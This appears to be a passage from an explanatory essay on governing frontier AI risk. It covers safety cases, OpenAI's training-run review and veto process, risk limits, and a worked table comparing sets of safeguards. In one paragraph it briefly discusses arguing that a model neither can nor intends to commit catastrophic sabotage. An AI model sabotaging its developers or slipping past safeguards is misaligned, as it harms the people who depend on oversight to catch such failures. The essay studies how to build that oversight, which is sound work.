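OpenAI has proposed a broader kind of argument, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI would like this documentation to meet the standard of a safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous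 as those for aviation or nuclear power.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that the guidelines include several checks on the people who write the case. Someone else on the team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and gives its own estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If staff later discover a problem that could invalidate the case, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

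The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not model release. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before its release. The reviewers consider whether the protections are sufficient as a whole, which is better than approving each one separately if they can fail together.

A safety case doesn't remove the problem of shared failures, however. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, discusses a plan to base a safety case on three largely independent arguments, including that the model isn't capable enough to commit catastrophic sabotage and that it doesn't intend to. Bowman now considers the plan "not that workable".

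Safety cases and loss simulations can support each other. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally give an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues add that safety cases don't usually estimate likelihood and severity, so those estimates should come from risk models.

In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on capability limits and prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each one. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that the leaders prefer to base the limits on perplexity (how well a model predicts text) together with other tests. Perplexity is again a measure of capability, so SaferAI's objection still applies. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

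### Meeting the limit first, then ranking the rest

The case for a limit is strongest when the people who could be harmed don't share in the savings from leaving a safeguard out. If the company in the worked example can lose only $500m, B's return is −58%, and hospitals and patients bear most of the loss if the company doesn't buy B. A limit protects them whether or not the safeguard is profitable for the company.

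The case for return on control is that money spent on a poor safeguard could prevent more harm elsewhere, but this holds only if someone spends the money there. In the two-world example, C costs $8m and prevents $3.4m of loss. If the same money bought backup systems for hospitals with a return of 100%, it would prevent $16m of loss. However, a company that decides against C may keep the $8m.

A company can use both methods by first finding the sets of safeguards that meet the limit, then choosing the set with the highest net benefit. Touzet and colleagues found a similar combination in all five industries they examined, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each industry requires firm guarantees against unacceptable events and uses probabilities for the wider range of risks.

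With b at 0.5, a limit on the yearly chance of a severe event would change the worked company's choice as follows:

| Limit | Best set that meets it | Chance of a severe event | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | 0.75% | $3.0m |
| 0.6% | A and C | 0.53% | $2.5m |
| 0.4% | A, B and C | 0.39% | $2.1m |
| 0.1% | None of them | – | – |

The 0.6% limit costs the company $0.5m a year in net benefit. Even without a limit, A and C would be the better set if a severe event cost more than about $2.2bn instead of $2bn. So if the analysis left out even a tenth of the harm to other people, the limit may lead to a better decision than the ranking did. If the limit were 0.1%, no available set would meet it, and the company would have to find a better safeguard or withdraw the model.

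OpenAI followed a similar order in August 2026. It required the strictest security for all work involving its Astra models, and paused many training runs and tests until they met that standard. Since it couldn't move everything at once, it prioritized safety and alignment work.

Touzet and colleagues leave policymakers to choose the limit on acceptable risk. They suggest that developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with the limit. Checking risk against a limit therefore requires many of the same uncertain estimates as calculating a return on control. If b is 0.8 instead of 0.5, A and C leave a 0.80% chance of a severe event, and even all three safeguards leave slightly more than 0.6%. A regulator that set the limit at 0.6% should therefore ask to see how C performs on attempts that got past the first filter.
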